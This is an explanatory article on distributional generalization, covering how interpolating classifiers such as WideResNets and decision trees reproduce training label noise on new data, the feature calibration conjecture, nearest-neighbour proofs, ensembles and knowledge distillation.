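# Distributional generalization: when trained models behave alike on training and test data, and what this means for fairness and robustness

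## What it means for a model to behave alike on training and test data

A trained machine-learning model shows distributional generalization when its outputs on its training data closely resemble its outputs on new data from the same source, in their whole pattern and not only in their average error. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) introduced the term and reports that some image classifiers repeat the particular mistakes in their training labels when they classify new pictures.

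A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to a training set of examples that each pair an input with a recorded label. They then test it on a test set, which contains other examples from the same source that were not used in the fitting. The usual measure is the average error, the share of examples on which the output differs from the label. In the ordinary sense, a model generalizes when its average error is about the same on both sets. This definition compares only averages, and two models with the same averages can make errors on very different examples.

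### The mislabelled cats

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Nakkiran and Bansal replaced the ten class names with two labels, animal and object, and used 50,000 images as a training set. They then added label noise by giving each cat a 30% chance of being mislabelled "object". As a result, about 1,500 of the 5,000 training cats had the wrong label, which is 3% of the training set.

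They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on this data. This large image network misclassifies only about 4% of test images when trained on the original ten classes. They kept training until the network reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this interpolation, and they call such a network an interpolating model.

The network labelled roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected. It would have been reasonable to expect the noise to have little effect on new images, since 70% of the training cats still had the right label and only 3% of all the training labels were wrong. It would also have been reasonable to expect a small number of errors spread across all the animals, since the two labels did not distinguish cats from dogs or deer.

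So the test errors fell on the same kinds of inputs as the errors in the training set, and at about the same rate. The most accurate classifier would label every cat an animal, because a cat's recorded label is "animal" with probability 70%. The network behaved more like a conditional sampler, a classifier whose output for an input resembles a random draw from the label probabilities for that input.

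Average error does not show how a model's mistakes are distributed across classes. If cats make up a tenth of the data, a model that mislabels 30% of cats and nothing else has an average error of 3%, measured against the true classes. A model that mislabels 3% of every class has the same average error, but mislabels cats only a tenth as often.

The result depends on the network and on how long it trains. Nakkiran and Bansal report that it disappears with a simpler fully connected network, which has an error of about 37% on the original ten classes. Such a network cannot reliably tell a cat from a dog, so it is unlikely to treat cats differently. The result also disappears if training stops early. A WideResNet at that stage has not yet fitted the wrong labels, so it does not label 30% of cats as objects even in the training data, and there is no such pattern to carry over to the test data.

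### Train distribution, test distribution and test functions

Nakkiran and Bansal define "behaves alike" by comparing two probability distributions over input-output pairs. To sample from the train distribution, one draws a training set, trains a model f on it, picks a training input x at random and records the pair (x, f(x)). The test distribution uses the same procedure, except that x is a new input from the same source as the training data. By this definition, each sample requires a new training set and a newly trained model, but in most of their experiments they trained a single model and ran it on the full training and test sets.

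An interpolating model outputs the recorded label for each training input, so its train distribution is the same as the distribution of inputs and labels in the source data. If the test distribution also matches the source data, the model's outputs on new images reproduce the pattern of labels in that data, including any faults.

Comparing two distributions over images directly is infeasible, so we compare them using test functions. A test function takes a pair (x, f(x)) and returns a number from 0 to 1. For example, one test function returns 1 if x is a cat and the output is "object", and 0 otherwise. In the cat experiment, its average is 0.03 on the training set and about 0.03 on the test set. Dividing by the cats' share of the images, 0.1, gives the earlier figure of 30%.

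Distributional generalization, in this first version, holds for a chosen family of test functions when

average of T(x, f(x)) on training inputs ≈ average of T(x, f(x)) on new inputs, for every T in the family.

The largest difference over the family is the gap, written Δ.

Ordinary generalization is the case where the family contains only one test function, T, which returns 1 when the output differs from the true class of x and 0 otherwise. The average of T is then the average error, so the condition above means that training error and test error are close. Distributional generalization extends this condition to more test functions.

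If the family includes every function with values from 0 to 1, the gap becomes the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With finitely many outcomes, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Suppose a network labels 35% of new cats as objects, against 30% of training cats. The distance between its output distributions on new and training cats is then ½ × (|0.35 − 0.30| + |0.65 − 0.70|) = 0.05.

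The distance also measures how well someone can guess which of the two distributions an outcome came from. If the outcome is equally likely to be drawn from either one, the best strategy is right with probability ½ plus half the distance. That is 52.5% at a distance of 0.05, barely better than a coin toss, and 100% at a distance of 1.

Requiring a small total variation distance would usually be too strict for interpolating models. Suppose the labels in a data set are all correct and an interpolating model errs on 20% of new images. The error function averages 0 on the training data and 0.2 on new data, so the distance is at least 0.2, no matter how well the outputs match in other respects. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore restrict the family of tests. In their main version, which they call feature calibration, a test can depend on the image only through a division into classes that the same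 training method could learn. For a WideResNet, the division into cats, dogs, trucks and so on qualifies, but a division of dogs by age might not.

### A definition that includes the recorded label and the model

Two years later Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, with Nakkiran among the co-authors, kept the name and changed what a test function may depend on. In their version it takes the whole example z, meaning the input together with its recorded label, and also the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A training method satisfies the definition with gap Δ when

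| average of φ(z; θ) on training examples − average of φ(z; θ) on new examples | ≤ Δ, for *every* function φ with values from 0 to 1.

This condition requires no choice of family. It is equivalent to a bound of Δ on the total variation distance between the distribution of (z, θ) when z comes from the training set and its distribution when z is new. The averages are over the draw of the training set and any randomness in training, so the bound applies to a training method, and a single model can still show a larger difference by chance.

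Access to the parameters matters because many properties of interest require running the model on more than one input, so they can't be measured from a single pair (x, f(x)). Testing resistance to adversarial examples requires computing a small change to the image, designed to mislead this particular model, and then measuring the result. Testing counterfactual fairness requires comparing the output for a person with the output for a version of the same person with a different sensitive attribute, such as gender. Under the second definition, the bound covers both properties.

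The bound also covers more than averages, because applying the same calculation to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. If Δ is small, the full distribution of any measurement on the model and an example is therefore similar on training data and new data. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), a related privacy paper that proposed a similar notion concurrently with Nakkiran and Bansal, illustrates why the full distribution matters. It describes a model that does not overfit by the ordinary criterion, because its average loss (the numerical penalty for bad outputs) is identical on training and test data. But on the test data, some individuals bear much more of that loss.

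### Why the cat network meets one definition and not the other

Any test on the pair (x, f(x)) is also a test on the example and the parameters, so the second definition is at least as demanding as the first. The cat example shows that it is strictly more demanding. Suppose the network's outputs on new cats behave like independent draws, "animal" with probability 0.7 and "object" with probability 0.3, and new cats are labeled by the same noisy procedure as the training cats. The cats then divide as follows.

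| Recorded label | Model's output | Share of training cats | Share of new cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | animal | 70% | 49% |
| object | object | 30% | 9% |
| animal | object | 0% | 21% |
| object | animal | 0% | 21% |

The model outputs "object" for 30% of the training cats and 9% + 21% = 30% of the new ones, so a test that uses only the animal's class and the output shows no difference. But the output matches the recorded label for 100% of the training cats and only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the new ones. The test function "does the output equal the recorded label?" therefore has a gap of 0.42 among cats. By the half-sum formula, this is also the total variation distance between the two columns of percentages.

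Feature calibration does not involve this test. A new cat's picture doesn't determine whether its recorded label will be correct, so the test's result can't be computed from the image and the output alone. It also depends on the label, which only the second definition includes.

The numbers are smaller over the whole data set because cats are a tenth of the images. If the network classified all the other images correctly, its disagreement with the recorded labels would be 0% in training and 4.2% on new data, so Δ would be at least 0.042. With 30% noise on every class, Δ would be at least 0.42.

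A theoretical result gives some support to the assumption of independent draws. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about networks that exactly fit noisy labels, where the noise flips each label independently with probability ε. For large enough training sets, the error on new noisy labels concentrates around 2ε(1 − ε). At ε = 0.3 that is 42%, the same as in the table. However, the proof concerns networks with binary weights, either the smallest network that fits the data or one picked at random from all those that fit, not a WideResNet trained in the usual way. The 58% is therefore best taken as an idealized figure for the cat experiment.

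The failure does not depend on that figure. No classifier can agree with the noisy labels of new cats more than 70% of the time on average, because the noise is unpredictable and the best strategy is always to predict "animal". An interpolating model agrees with 100% of the training cats' labels, so its gap among cats is at least 0.30, whatever it outputs on new cats. With noisy labels, exact fitting therefore rules out a very small Δ under the second definition. Kulynych and colleagues instead achieve a small Δ through differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model.

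### A small gap is not good performance

A model can have no gap and still be useless. One that ignores its training data and labels every picture "animal" behaves identically on old and new images, so its gap is exactly zero under both definitions. The cat network is a less extreme case, since it gets more cats wrong the better its test behaviour matches its training labels. Measured against the true classes, it mislabels 30% of new cats, while the best rule would mislabel none. Measured against recorded labels as noisy as those in training, the idealized sampler errs on 42% of new cats and the best rule on 30%.

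More data does not necessarily fix this. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained WideResNets to interpolation on a similar task, distinguishing animals from vehicles, while varying the amount of label noise and the size of the training set. Noisier labels produced more test error, and the extra error persisted as the training set grew. It did not persist in networks whose training was stopped early.

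A model can also satisfy the second definition and still perform poorly. Kulynych and colleagues discuss theoretical work showing that a differentially private model may have to make some error on small groups. Their own result guarantees only that this error will be similar on training and new data.

When the gap is small, a developer can look for a problem early, in the training data, and try to fix it there. But this works only for measurements that the definition in question covers. In the cat experiment, checking the outputs against the recorded labels would have shown a perfect score in training. To find the problem, the developer would have needed to know which images were cats and count how many the model labelled as objects.

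Both definitions also assume that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same source, and neither guarantees anything when the source changes. Suppose someone used the cat network on an animal shelter's photographs, half of which show cats. If the network still labelled 30% of cats as objects, these mistakes would rise from 3% to 15% of all its predictions. The 30% rate might also change, because the shelter's cats may look different from those in CIFAR-10 and be photographed in different light.

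## How models that fit their training labels reproduce them on new data

Nakkiran and Bansal drew a general conjecture, called feature calibration, from the cat experiment. It predicts the groups of inputs for which a model's outputs on new data should match the pattern of its training labels, and how closely they should match.

### Learnable features and the conjecture

A feature, in this sense, is any rule that sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes. The ten CIFAR-10 categories are a feature of the photographs, and so is "grass visible or not". To find out whether a feature is learnable, one picks a training method and a number of examples n, and then runs a test:

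1. Draw n inputs from the source and discard their recorded labels.
2. Label each input with its class under the feature.
3. Train a new model on these inputs and labels by the chosen method.
4. Draw a new input and check whether the model outputs the right class for it.

The feature is learnable with error α if the check in step 4 fails with probability at most α. Nakkiran and Bansal call such a feature "distinguishable" and write ε for the error.

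The value of α depends on the feature, the method, n and the source of the inputs. For the ten CIFAR-10 categories, α is about 0.04 with a WideResNet-28-10 and about 0.37 with a fully connected network with three hidden layers. The coarser division into animals and objects is learnable for the fully connected network, which separates them with an error of about 8%. The definition of α doesn't use the labels of the actual task, so noise in those labels doesn't change α.

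The conjecture concerns an interpolating model f, trained on the task's own labels y. For every feature L that is learnable with error α, and for new inputs x,

total variation distance between (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) ≤ α.

Within each class of the feature, the model outputs labels in about the same proportions as they occur in the data source. Nakkiran and Bansal state this for every "natural" data source, number of examples and family of interpolating models.

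The four steps only establish what the training method can learn. The conjecture itself is about a model trained once, on the task's labels, which doesn't need to be shown the feature. A single network should therefore match the proportions for every learnable feature at once, including features nobody has defined. The intuition is that a method able to separate cats from dogs will treat a new cat as similar to the training cats and label it accordingly. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture, under a mild condition, for the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example.

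The bound is loose for cats because it applies to the data set as a whole. Cats are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a change in the share of cats called objects changes the total variation distance by only a tenth as much. With α = 0.04, the network could call anywhere from none to 70% of the cats objects without violating the conjecture. Using the simpler feature "cat or not" might lower α, but even α = 0.01 would allow anywhere from 20% to 40%. The training and test shares in the cat experiment agreed much more closely than the conjecture requires.

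The conjecture is true by definition when the labels have no noise and the feature is the label itself, because α and the distance are then both equal to the model's test error. A test of the conjecture is informative only if the labels are noisy, or if the feature is something other than the label and the model makes many mistakes on the task.

### Experiments on images and tables

The simplest feature puts every input into the same group. Any method can learn it without error, so α is zero and the conjecture predicts that each label's share of the model's outputs equals its share in the source. To test this, Nakkiran and Bansal built an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with 500 images of the first class, 1,000 of the second and so on up to 5,000 of the tenth. The classes' shares ranged from 1.8% to 18.2% in both the training and test sets. They trained several models to fit every training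 label. These included a fully connected network, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the WideResNet) and a Gaussian kernel classifier, which scores a new input by its similarity to each training input. Test errors ranged from 9% to 41%, but even the inaccurate models output the ten labels in roughly the training proportions.

Maximizing accuracy does not guarantee that a model will reproduce its training label frequencies on new data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when two classes overlap heavily, the most accurate classifier can predict the same label almost every time, even if the labels are almost equally common.

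The conjecture's predictions differ most from those of the best possible classifier when labels are noisy. Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled the first CIFAR-10 class, airplanes, as the second, automobiles, with a probability p that they varied from 0 to 1. The best classifier would label every airplane correctly when p is below one half and call every airplane an automobile when p is above it. A WideResNet instead mislabelled new airplanes at a rate close to p. At p = 0.4, for example, it called roughly 40% of them automobiles.

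In another experiment, they gave each image a label of 0 or 1. The chance of a 1 rose in steps of 10 percentage points, from 0% for the first class to 90% for the tenth. The WideResNet reproduced these rates on new images. The fully connected network, for which the ten classes have an α of 0.37, matched them less well.

They then randomly changed labels in all ten classes at once. Each image had a 50% chance of keeping its label, and 20% and 30% chances of getting the labels of two other classes, which were picked at random for each class. They computed one confusion matrix, which shows how often images of each true class receive each label, for the training labels and another for the WideResNet's outputs on new images. The two matrices had entries close to zero in the same places and similar values elsewhere. The best classifier would have ignored the noise, since the correct label was still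 the most common one in every class.

Chen, Liao and colleagues reported much the same result a year earlier in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019), and called it "generalization in distribution". They trained a ResNet-110 on one half of a CIFAR-10 dataset with noisy labels and tested it on the other half. When 70% of the labels were changed to a random other class, the network's confusion matrix on the unseen half was close to the matrix of probabilities with which the noise changed each class to another.

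The match also yields a formula for accuracy, which extends the earlier 58% calculation for cats to c classes. If noise changes a label with probability ε, spread evenly over the other c − 1 classes, and the network's outputs are independent draws from the same probabilities, then

probability of agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1).

For ten classes, this gives an accuracy of 64% at 20% noise and 28% at 50% noise. Chen and colleagues measured accuracies close to this curve, some slightly below it, which makes sense because a network also makes errors when trained on clean labels.

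A network that fits noisy labels reproduces the noise on new data, and this regularity can be used to find wrong labels. A network trained on one half of the data classifies the other half, and an example is kept only if the network's output matches its recorded label. At 50% noise, the formula implies that 90% of the kept labels are correct, because the output and the recorded label act like two independent draws, which rarely make the same mistake. One pass also discards half of the correctly labelled images. After four passes, the procedure recovered about 90% of the correctly labelled images, and around 10% of the labels it kept were wrong.

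Decision trees, like neural networks, behave this way. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions about its attributes, and Nakkiran and Bansal grew trees until each final branch held a single training example. One task was to classify sequences of 60 DNA letters by which of two types of splice junction they surround, if either. When the researchers changed one class's labels to another with probabilities of up to 50%, the trees gave new sequences from that class the same wrong label at about the same rates. Trees trained to identify the grape variety of wines, or whether mushrooms were edible, also reproduced the label noise on new examples.

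These results are evidence against the loss function as the explanation for the match. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, but the trees showed the match without such a loss. Accurate probabilities also would not produce the match, since a network that gave every cat a 70% probability of "animal" and then output the most likely label would never call a cat an object.

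Two further experiments involved no added noise. In one, Nakkiran and Bansal trained a ResNet-50 to predict the attribute "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with yes-or-no attributes. They chose this task because the network does poorly on it, with an error of about 20%. Within groups defined by other attributes that such a network can learn, including "male" and "wearing lipstick", the share of photographs it classified as attractive was close to the share labelled attractive, so its errors in the two directions roughly cancelled.

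The other experiment used ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, of which 116 are varieties of dog. AlexNet, an early image network, classifies only 56.5% of images correctly but rarely mistakes a dog for something else. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and the networks tested labeled close to that share of the dogs as terriers.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,000 classes | Error on dog or not dog | Share of dogs called terriers |
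|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-8 | 46.4% | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| BagNet-32 | 66.7% | 0.8% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.4% | 22.9% |

This is weaker evidence than the noise experiments. Nakkiran and Bansal used pretrained networks from a public collection and do not report whether they fit all their training labels. AlexNet also misjudges whether a dog is a terrier for only 8.7% of dogs, so its share of terriers could not have been off by more than 8.7 points. Under the conjecture, the difference could be as large as about 14 points, because dogs are only 11.6% of the classes. The actual difference of 1.5 points is well within both limits, but a classifier with no tendency towards feature calibration could also have produced it, if it mistook terriers for other dogs about as often as it mistook other dogs for terriers.

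### Weak networks, early stopping and votes

The cat experiment fails with a fully connected network and with early stopping, but neither failure contradicts the conjecture. For the fully connected network, α is larger than the fraction of the data that are cats, so the bound does not restrict how the network labels them. The early-stopped network does not interpolate its training data, so the conjecture does not apply to it.

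Ensembles are true exceptions. A random forest predicts the label by a vote among decision trees, a deep ensemble by a vote among neural networks, and the k-nearest-neighbour rule by a vote among the k training examples most similar to the input. Nakkiran and Bansal found that all three come much closer to the best possible classifier than their individual members do, especially when labels are noisy.

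Suppose each member of an ensemble calls a given cat an object with probability 30%, independently of the others. A majority of three does so with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. The probability is 16.3% for five members, 7.8% for eleven, and below 0.1% for 101. Real members share training data and make some of the same mistakes, so the decline may be slower in practice. Nikolaou (2026) proves in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that, for independently trained members, the chance that the vote differs from the most frequent output shrinks exponentially with the number of members. The vote helps only where the most frequent output is right. If 70% of the training cats had the wrong label, a large ensemble would call almost every cat an object and do worse than a single network.

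The explanation assumes that each member's output for a particular cat is like a random draw. Feature calibration is a weaker claim about averages over all cats. It would also hold if every network made the same mistakes on the same 30% of them, in which case a vote would change nothing. Nakkiran and Bansal tested the stronger claim on MNIST's handwritten digits, after relabelling 40% of the zeros as ones. They trained 100 Gaussian kernel classifiers on different random samples of 5,000 digits and compared the distribution of their outputs for each test digit with the true label probabilities. The total variation distance between the two averaged 0.036. This average is weak support on its own, because only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, so an ensemble whose members always gave the correct digit would also have averaged about 0.04. The ensembles' better performance under label noise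 is more convincing, since a vote can improve on its members only if they make different mistakes.

Nakkiran and Bansal's proof for the nearest-neighbour rule still applies if the rule looks at k neighbours and copies the label of one at random. If the rule takes the majority label of the same neighbours instead, its predictions no longer match the distribution of the training labels, so the vote causes the mismatch.

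Nikolaou compared five learning methods on one artificial task with two labels. Each input had one informative attribute and 16 irrelevant bits. Noise flipped 20% of the labels for half the values of the attribute and 10% for the others. The best possible classifier errs on 15% of new noisy labels, and a perfect conditional sampler would err on 25%. With 4,096 training examples, all five methods fitted about 99.9% of their training labels.

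| Method | Error above the best possible |
|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4% |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 12.5% |
| Single decision tree | 13.1% |

The single tree and the nearest-neighbour rule reproduce the noise and make some additional mistakes, probably because of the irrelevant bits. The random forest removes nearly all of the noise. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, falls in between.

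Memorize-and-smooth is the hardest result to reconcile with the conjecture, because it is a single model rather than a vote among trained models. Nikolaou constructed it as a lookup table that returns the recorded label for any training input and, for any other input, the most common label among training examples with the same informative attribute. This method could learn the division into the two true classes almost perfectly, so α is close to zero. Yet it mislabels almost no new inputs, while 15% of the labels in the source are wrong, so the total variation distance is about 0.15. Fitting every training label is therefore not enough to make a model reproduce the noise; whether it does also depends on how it labels inputs that fall between its training examples.

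### Models that do not fit every label

There is no reason to expect a model that has not fitted the noise to reproduce it on new data. Its outputs on new data may still match its outputs on the training data, which is all that distributional generalization requires.

Nakkiran and Bansal tested this on MNIST with scrambled labels. They trained a Gaussian kernel classifier with different amounts of regularization, a penalty that discourages fitting individual labels. With no penalty, the classifier fitted all the noise and reproduced it on new digits. As they raised the penalty, the noise faded almost identically from the training and test confusion matrices, and the classifier moved closer to the best possible one. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, both matrices showed little noise early in training, and it appeared in both together as training continued.

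A simpler experiment by Mallinar and colleagues shows when the change begins. They trained fully connected networks to predict a number that was always 1 plus random noise with a variance of 1. The networks soon came close to the best possible test error. The test error began to rise once the training error fell below the noise variance, which can happen only if a model fits the noise, and eventually levelled off above the best possible value.

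For such models, Nakkiran and Bansal offer only an informal conjecture that the joint distribution of feature class and output should be similar on training data and new data for "many" features, which they do not specify. The earlier definition does not carry over directly, because it is unclear whether an early-stopped network should match on the features it could learn in its shortened training or on those a fully trained network could learn. Without an answer, α is undefined, so there is no prediction of how close the match should be.

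Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, which makes noisy labels hard to fit. Training accuracy levelled off at 58% with 70% noise and reached only 24% with 90% noise. The test results still followed the formulas for a model that draws its outputs from the noisy label probabilities. So a network may be able to reproduce the proportions of the labels without fitting every one, as long as it trains until it stops improving.

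### Which data and which methods

The conjecture is meant to hold for all "natural" distributions, but Nakkiran and Bansal do not define "natural". This is a serious weakness in a formal statement, because a defender could dismiss any counterexample as unnatural. The phrase "family of interpolating models" has a similar problem, since random forests can fit every training label and still violate the conjecture. They acknowledge that they have not specified which classifiers and distributions the conjecture covers, and present it as a description of the main behaviour.

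Theoretical work shows that some such restriction is necessary. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) constructs interpolating rules that approach the best possible classifier as the data grows. Each wrongly labelled training example still causes errors, but only within a small region around it, where new inputs rarely land. Memorize-and-smooth is an extreme version of this, in which each region contains only the training example itself.

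Whether fitting noisy labels causes errors on new data can depend on the distribution of the inputs, even for the same type of model. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies networks that are built from ReLUs, a standard unit, and fit noisy labels exactly. When each input is a single number drawn uniformly from an interval, the fitted noise provably causes errors on new inputs, and more noise causes more errors, but in high dimensions the noise has almost no effect on accuracy.

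Mallinar and colleagues point out that many of the proofs that noise is harmless require at least as many dimensions as training examples. CIFAR-10 is not high-dimensional in this sense, because each image consists of 3,072 numbers and there are 50,000 training images. Mallinar and colleagues argue that real tasks have a fixed dimension while the amount of data can keep growing. In the interpolating ResNets they tested, test error rose linearly with the share of flipped labels, with a slope of about one, as feature calibration predicts for otherwise accurate networks. They consider the slope unexplained, and they did not test very large models or data sets.

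Results for kernel methods are less consistent. In the test with unbalanced classes, α is zero, so the conjecture taken literally allows no difference beyond chance, but Nakkiran and Bansal report that the kernel deviated slightly. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) reports that interpolating kernel classifiers stayed close to the best possible error even when the labels were very noisy. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST experiment, in which an unregularized Gaussian kernel reproduced its training label noise on new digits.

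Mallinar and colleagues offer a partial explanation, for kernels that predict numbers instead of classes. A model that copied a fresh noisy value for every new input would add an error equal to the variance of the noise. They calculate that an unregularized Laplace kernel adds only 1/d of that variance when the inputs have d dimensions and the data is plentiful, which means all of it in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. The calculation relies on approximations from physics but agrees with their simulations. With an unregularized Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit as the amount of data increases. Kernel methods therefore differ too much for a single prediction to cover them all, and the same may be true of interpolating models.

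Research on bias raises a different difficulty, which involves ordinary group differences in the data rather than artificial noise. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) examined models that predict a class for some groups more often than the training data would suggest. This happened mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class. The CelebA experiment also pairs an easy feature with a hard task, but feature calibration predicts that the rates will match under those conditions. The conflict may come partly from the stage of training, since amplification varied greatly during training and the conjecture applies only once a model has fitted its labels. The slack in the bound may also explain some of it. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the model can recognize it with an error of 1%, the predicted rate for that group could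 be off by as much as 20 percentage points without contradicting the conjecture.

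## Why fitted label noise reappears on new data

A model can fit a wrong label without repeating the mistake on new inputs, as memorize-and-smooth does. To explain feature calibration, we therefore need to show how fitted labels affect the outputs on new inputs. A full proof exists for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the recorded label of the most similar training input. For neural networks, the explanation is still partly an analogy with that rule.

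### The nearest-neighbour proof

Let x be a new input, x′ its nearest training input and y′ the recorded label of x′, so that the rule outputs f(x) = y′. Let L be a feature that the rule can learn with error α. Nakkiran and Bansal add one assumption, a regularity condition. If one draws a training set and a new input at random, the neighbour x′ must have nearly the same distribution as a randomly drawn input. With ρ for the total variation distance between these two distributions, the theorem is

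total variation distance between (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) ≤ α + ρ.

The proof starts from the pair (L(x), y′) and changes it in two steps.

1. Replace L(x) with L(x′). When the rule learns the feature itself, it copies the class of the nearest training input, so it errs exactly when L(x′) differs from L(x). This happens with probability at most α, so the replacement moves the distribution by at most α.
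2. Replace (L(x′), y′) with the class and label of a fresh example. The rule picks x′ by comparing inputs only, so y′ is still an ordinary draw from the label probabilities for x′. The neighbour and its label can differ from a fresh example only in how the input is distributed, which adds at most ρ.

In the cat example, a new cat's nearest neighbour is usually another cat, and these neighbours are close to a random sample of the cats in the training set. About 30% of them are labelled "object". Since the rule copies the neighbour's label, it also labels about 30% of new cats "object".

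The theorem holds for any number of dimensions, measure of similarity or amount of data, which affect the bound only through α and ρ. If the rule compares photographs pixel by pixel, a cat's nearest neighbour may often be some other animal, in which case α is large and the bound is of little use. ρ grows when some inputs are rarely nearest neighbours. For example, if 1% of images are so unusual that they are never the nearest neighbour of any image, even another unusual one, ρ is at least 0.01.

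The second step fails for a majority vote over k neighbours. That step holds only if the output is the label of one neighbour, chosen without looking at the labels, whereas a vote returns the most common of the k labels. If a cat's eleven nearest neighbours are all cats, the first step holds perfectly, but the vote returns "object" with probability 7.8% rather than 30%. Nikolaou proves that with two labels, a fixed odd k and a growing training set, the chance that the vote goes against the more likely label is at most e^(−2k(p − ½)²), where p is the probability of either label at that input. At p = 0.3, this bound shrinks as k grows and is below 2% for k = 51.

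With more than one neighbour, the rule also generally no longer fits all the training labels, because the neighbours of a mislabelled example can outvote it. The conjecture therefore doesn't strictly apply to the rule.

### From groups of inputs to single inputs

Besides feature calibration, which concerns averages over groups, Nakkiran and Bansal propose a stronger, pointwise claim. Take a single new photograph of a cat and retrain the network many times, each time on a fresh noisy training set. About 30% of the resulting networks should call that particular cat an object. In general, for most inputs x,

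probability that a newly trained f outputs label y for x ≈ probability of label y given x.

If this holds, repeated training estimates the label probabilities for a single input, a task statisticians call conditional density estimation.

The approximation can only be as fine as the distinctions the method can learn. Suppose half of the cats are old, and the noise mislabels 60% of the old cats as objects and none of the young ones. A network that cannot tell a cat's age would call any cat an object with probability 30%, which is the wrong probability for both old and young cats. Nakkiran and Bansal's more careful version therefore uses the label probabilities within the finest group of inputs that the method can distinguish. They do not define "finest" formally, so the conjecture remains informal.

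Their evidence is preliminary. The one direct test, the MNIST experiment with 100 kernel classifiers, gives only weak support. They had too few digits for fully independent training sets, so they drew every set from the same collection and added new noise each time. For neural networks and decision trees, they report that retraining on the same data with new random choices had a similar effect. Retraining this way cannot work for the nearest-neighbour rule, which involves no random choices, so its output changes only when the data change.

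For that rule, however, Nikolaou proves the pointwise claim when there are two labels and their probabilities vary continuously with the input. As the training set grows, the rule's output at almost every input approaches a fresh draw from the label probabilities there. With 30% noise, its error on new noisy labels therefore approaches 42%, as in the cat table.

### Conditional samplers

*Knowledge Distillation* (Kaplun, Malach et al., 2022) turns the pointwise claim into a formal definition. The definition compares the distribution of (x, f(x)), where f is a model trained on m examples and x is a new input, with the distribution of (x, y), where y is the input's label. A training method is a conditional sampler for a data source if the total variation distance between the two distributions falls below any chosen level once m is large enough. Inputs are distributed the same way in both, so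 this distance equals the average over inputs of the distance between the method's output probabilities and the true label probabilities. The average distance of 0.036 in the MNIST experiment is an estimate of this quantity.

The definition is stricter than feature calibration because it does not group inputs by a feature, but weaker because it applies only in the limit of plentiful data, while the conjecture gives a bound for every training set size.

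A sampler is a poor classifier, but a method can become a sampler with far less data than it needs to become accurate. Suppose every input is identical and 51% of the labels are "animal". A method that sees one example and always repeats its label is already a perfect sampler, since it outputs "animal" with probability 51% over the draw of that example. Finding the more common label takes on the order of 1/γ² examples, where the margin γ is the difference between the two labels' probabilities. Here γ is 0.02, so this takes thousands of examples.

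Kaplun and colleagues prove that two methods are samplers. One is the nearest-neighbour rule, provided that the label probabilities change only gradually across inputs. The proof covers nearly all of the data with small regions, within which the label probabilities hardly vary. With enough training examples, every region that matters contains at least one.

The other example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. It takes a single number as input and fits every label with the smallest possible weights. Such a network joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. If the two labels are +1 and −1, a line between a +1 and a −1 crosses zero exactly halfway, so the sign of the output is the label of the nearer training point. Between training points, the network therefore gives the same labels as the nearest-neighbour rule. This result depends on the small weights.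 A network with large weights could output "animal" everywhere except in very narrow spikes at the training points labelled "object", and would then fit all the noise while almost never repeating it on new data.

For networks with more than one input, Kaplun and colleagues establish a weaker property, and only for well-clustered data. They call a method a teacher if, for almost every input, its most likely output is the most likely label, by at least nearly the original margin. Every sampler is a teacher, and so is every method that approaches the best possible classifier. The k-nearest-neighbour vote is also a teacher, because voting makes the more likely label even more likely.

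### Training a student on a sampler's labels

In knowledge distillation, a student model trains on labels that other models, called teachers, assign to unlabelled inputs. Kaplun and colleagues analyse two versions. In one, the teachers vote on the label for each input. In the other, a randomly chosen teacher labels each input, which requires running only one model per input but leaves the noise in the student's training labels.

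The student can still learn to ignore that noise. Suppose there are many ideal samplers, each trained on data in which 30% of cats are mislabelled as objects, and a randomly chosen sampler labels each of 10,000 new cat photographs. About 3,000 photographs get the label "object". A student that must give every cat the same label disagrees with about 3,000 labels if it answers "animal" and about 7,000 if it answers "object", so training favours "animal". A student flexible enough to fit all 10,000 labels could instead become another sampler. The student therefore needs more new inputs than it can memorize, which is often feasible because the inputs need no human labels.

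The table compares the approaches for cats, assuming that the samplers err independently. If a classifier classifies a fraction q of new cats as objects, regardless of which cats have wrong labels, its predictions disagree with the recorded labels for 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q of the cats.

| Method | New cats called objects | Disagreement with new noisy labels | Models run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
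| One sampler | 30% | 42% | 1 |
| Vote of 11 samplers | 7.8% | 33.1% | 11 |
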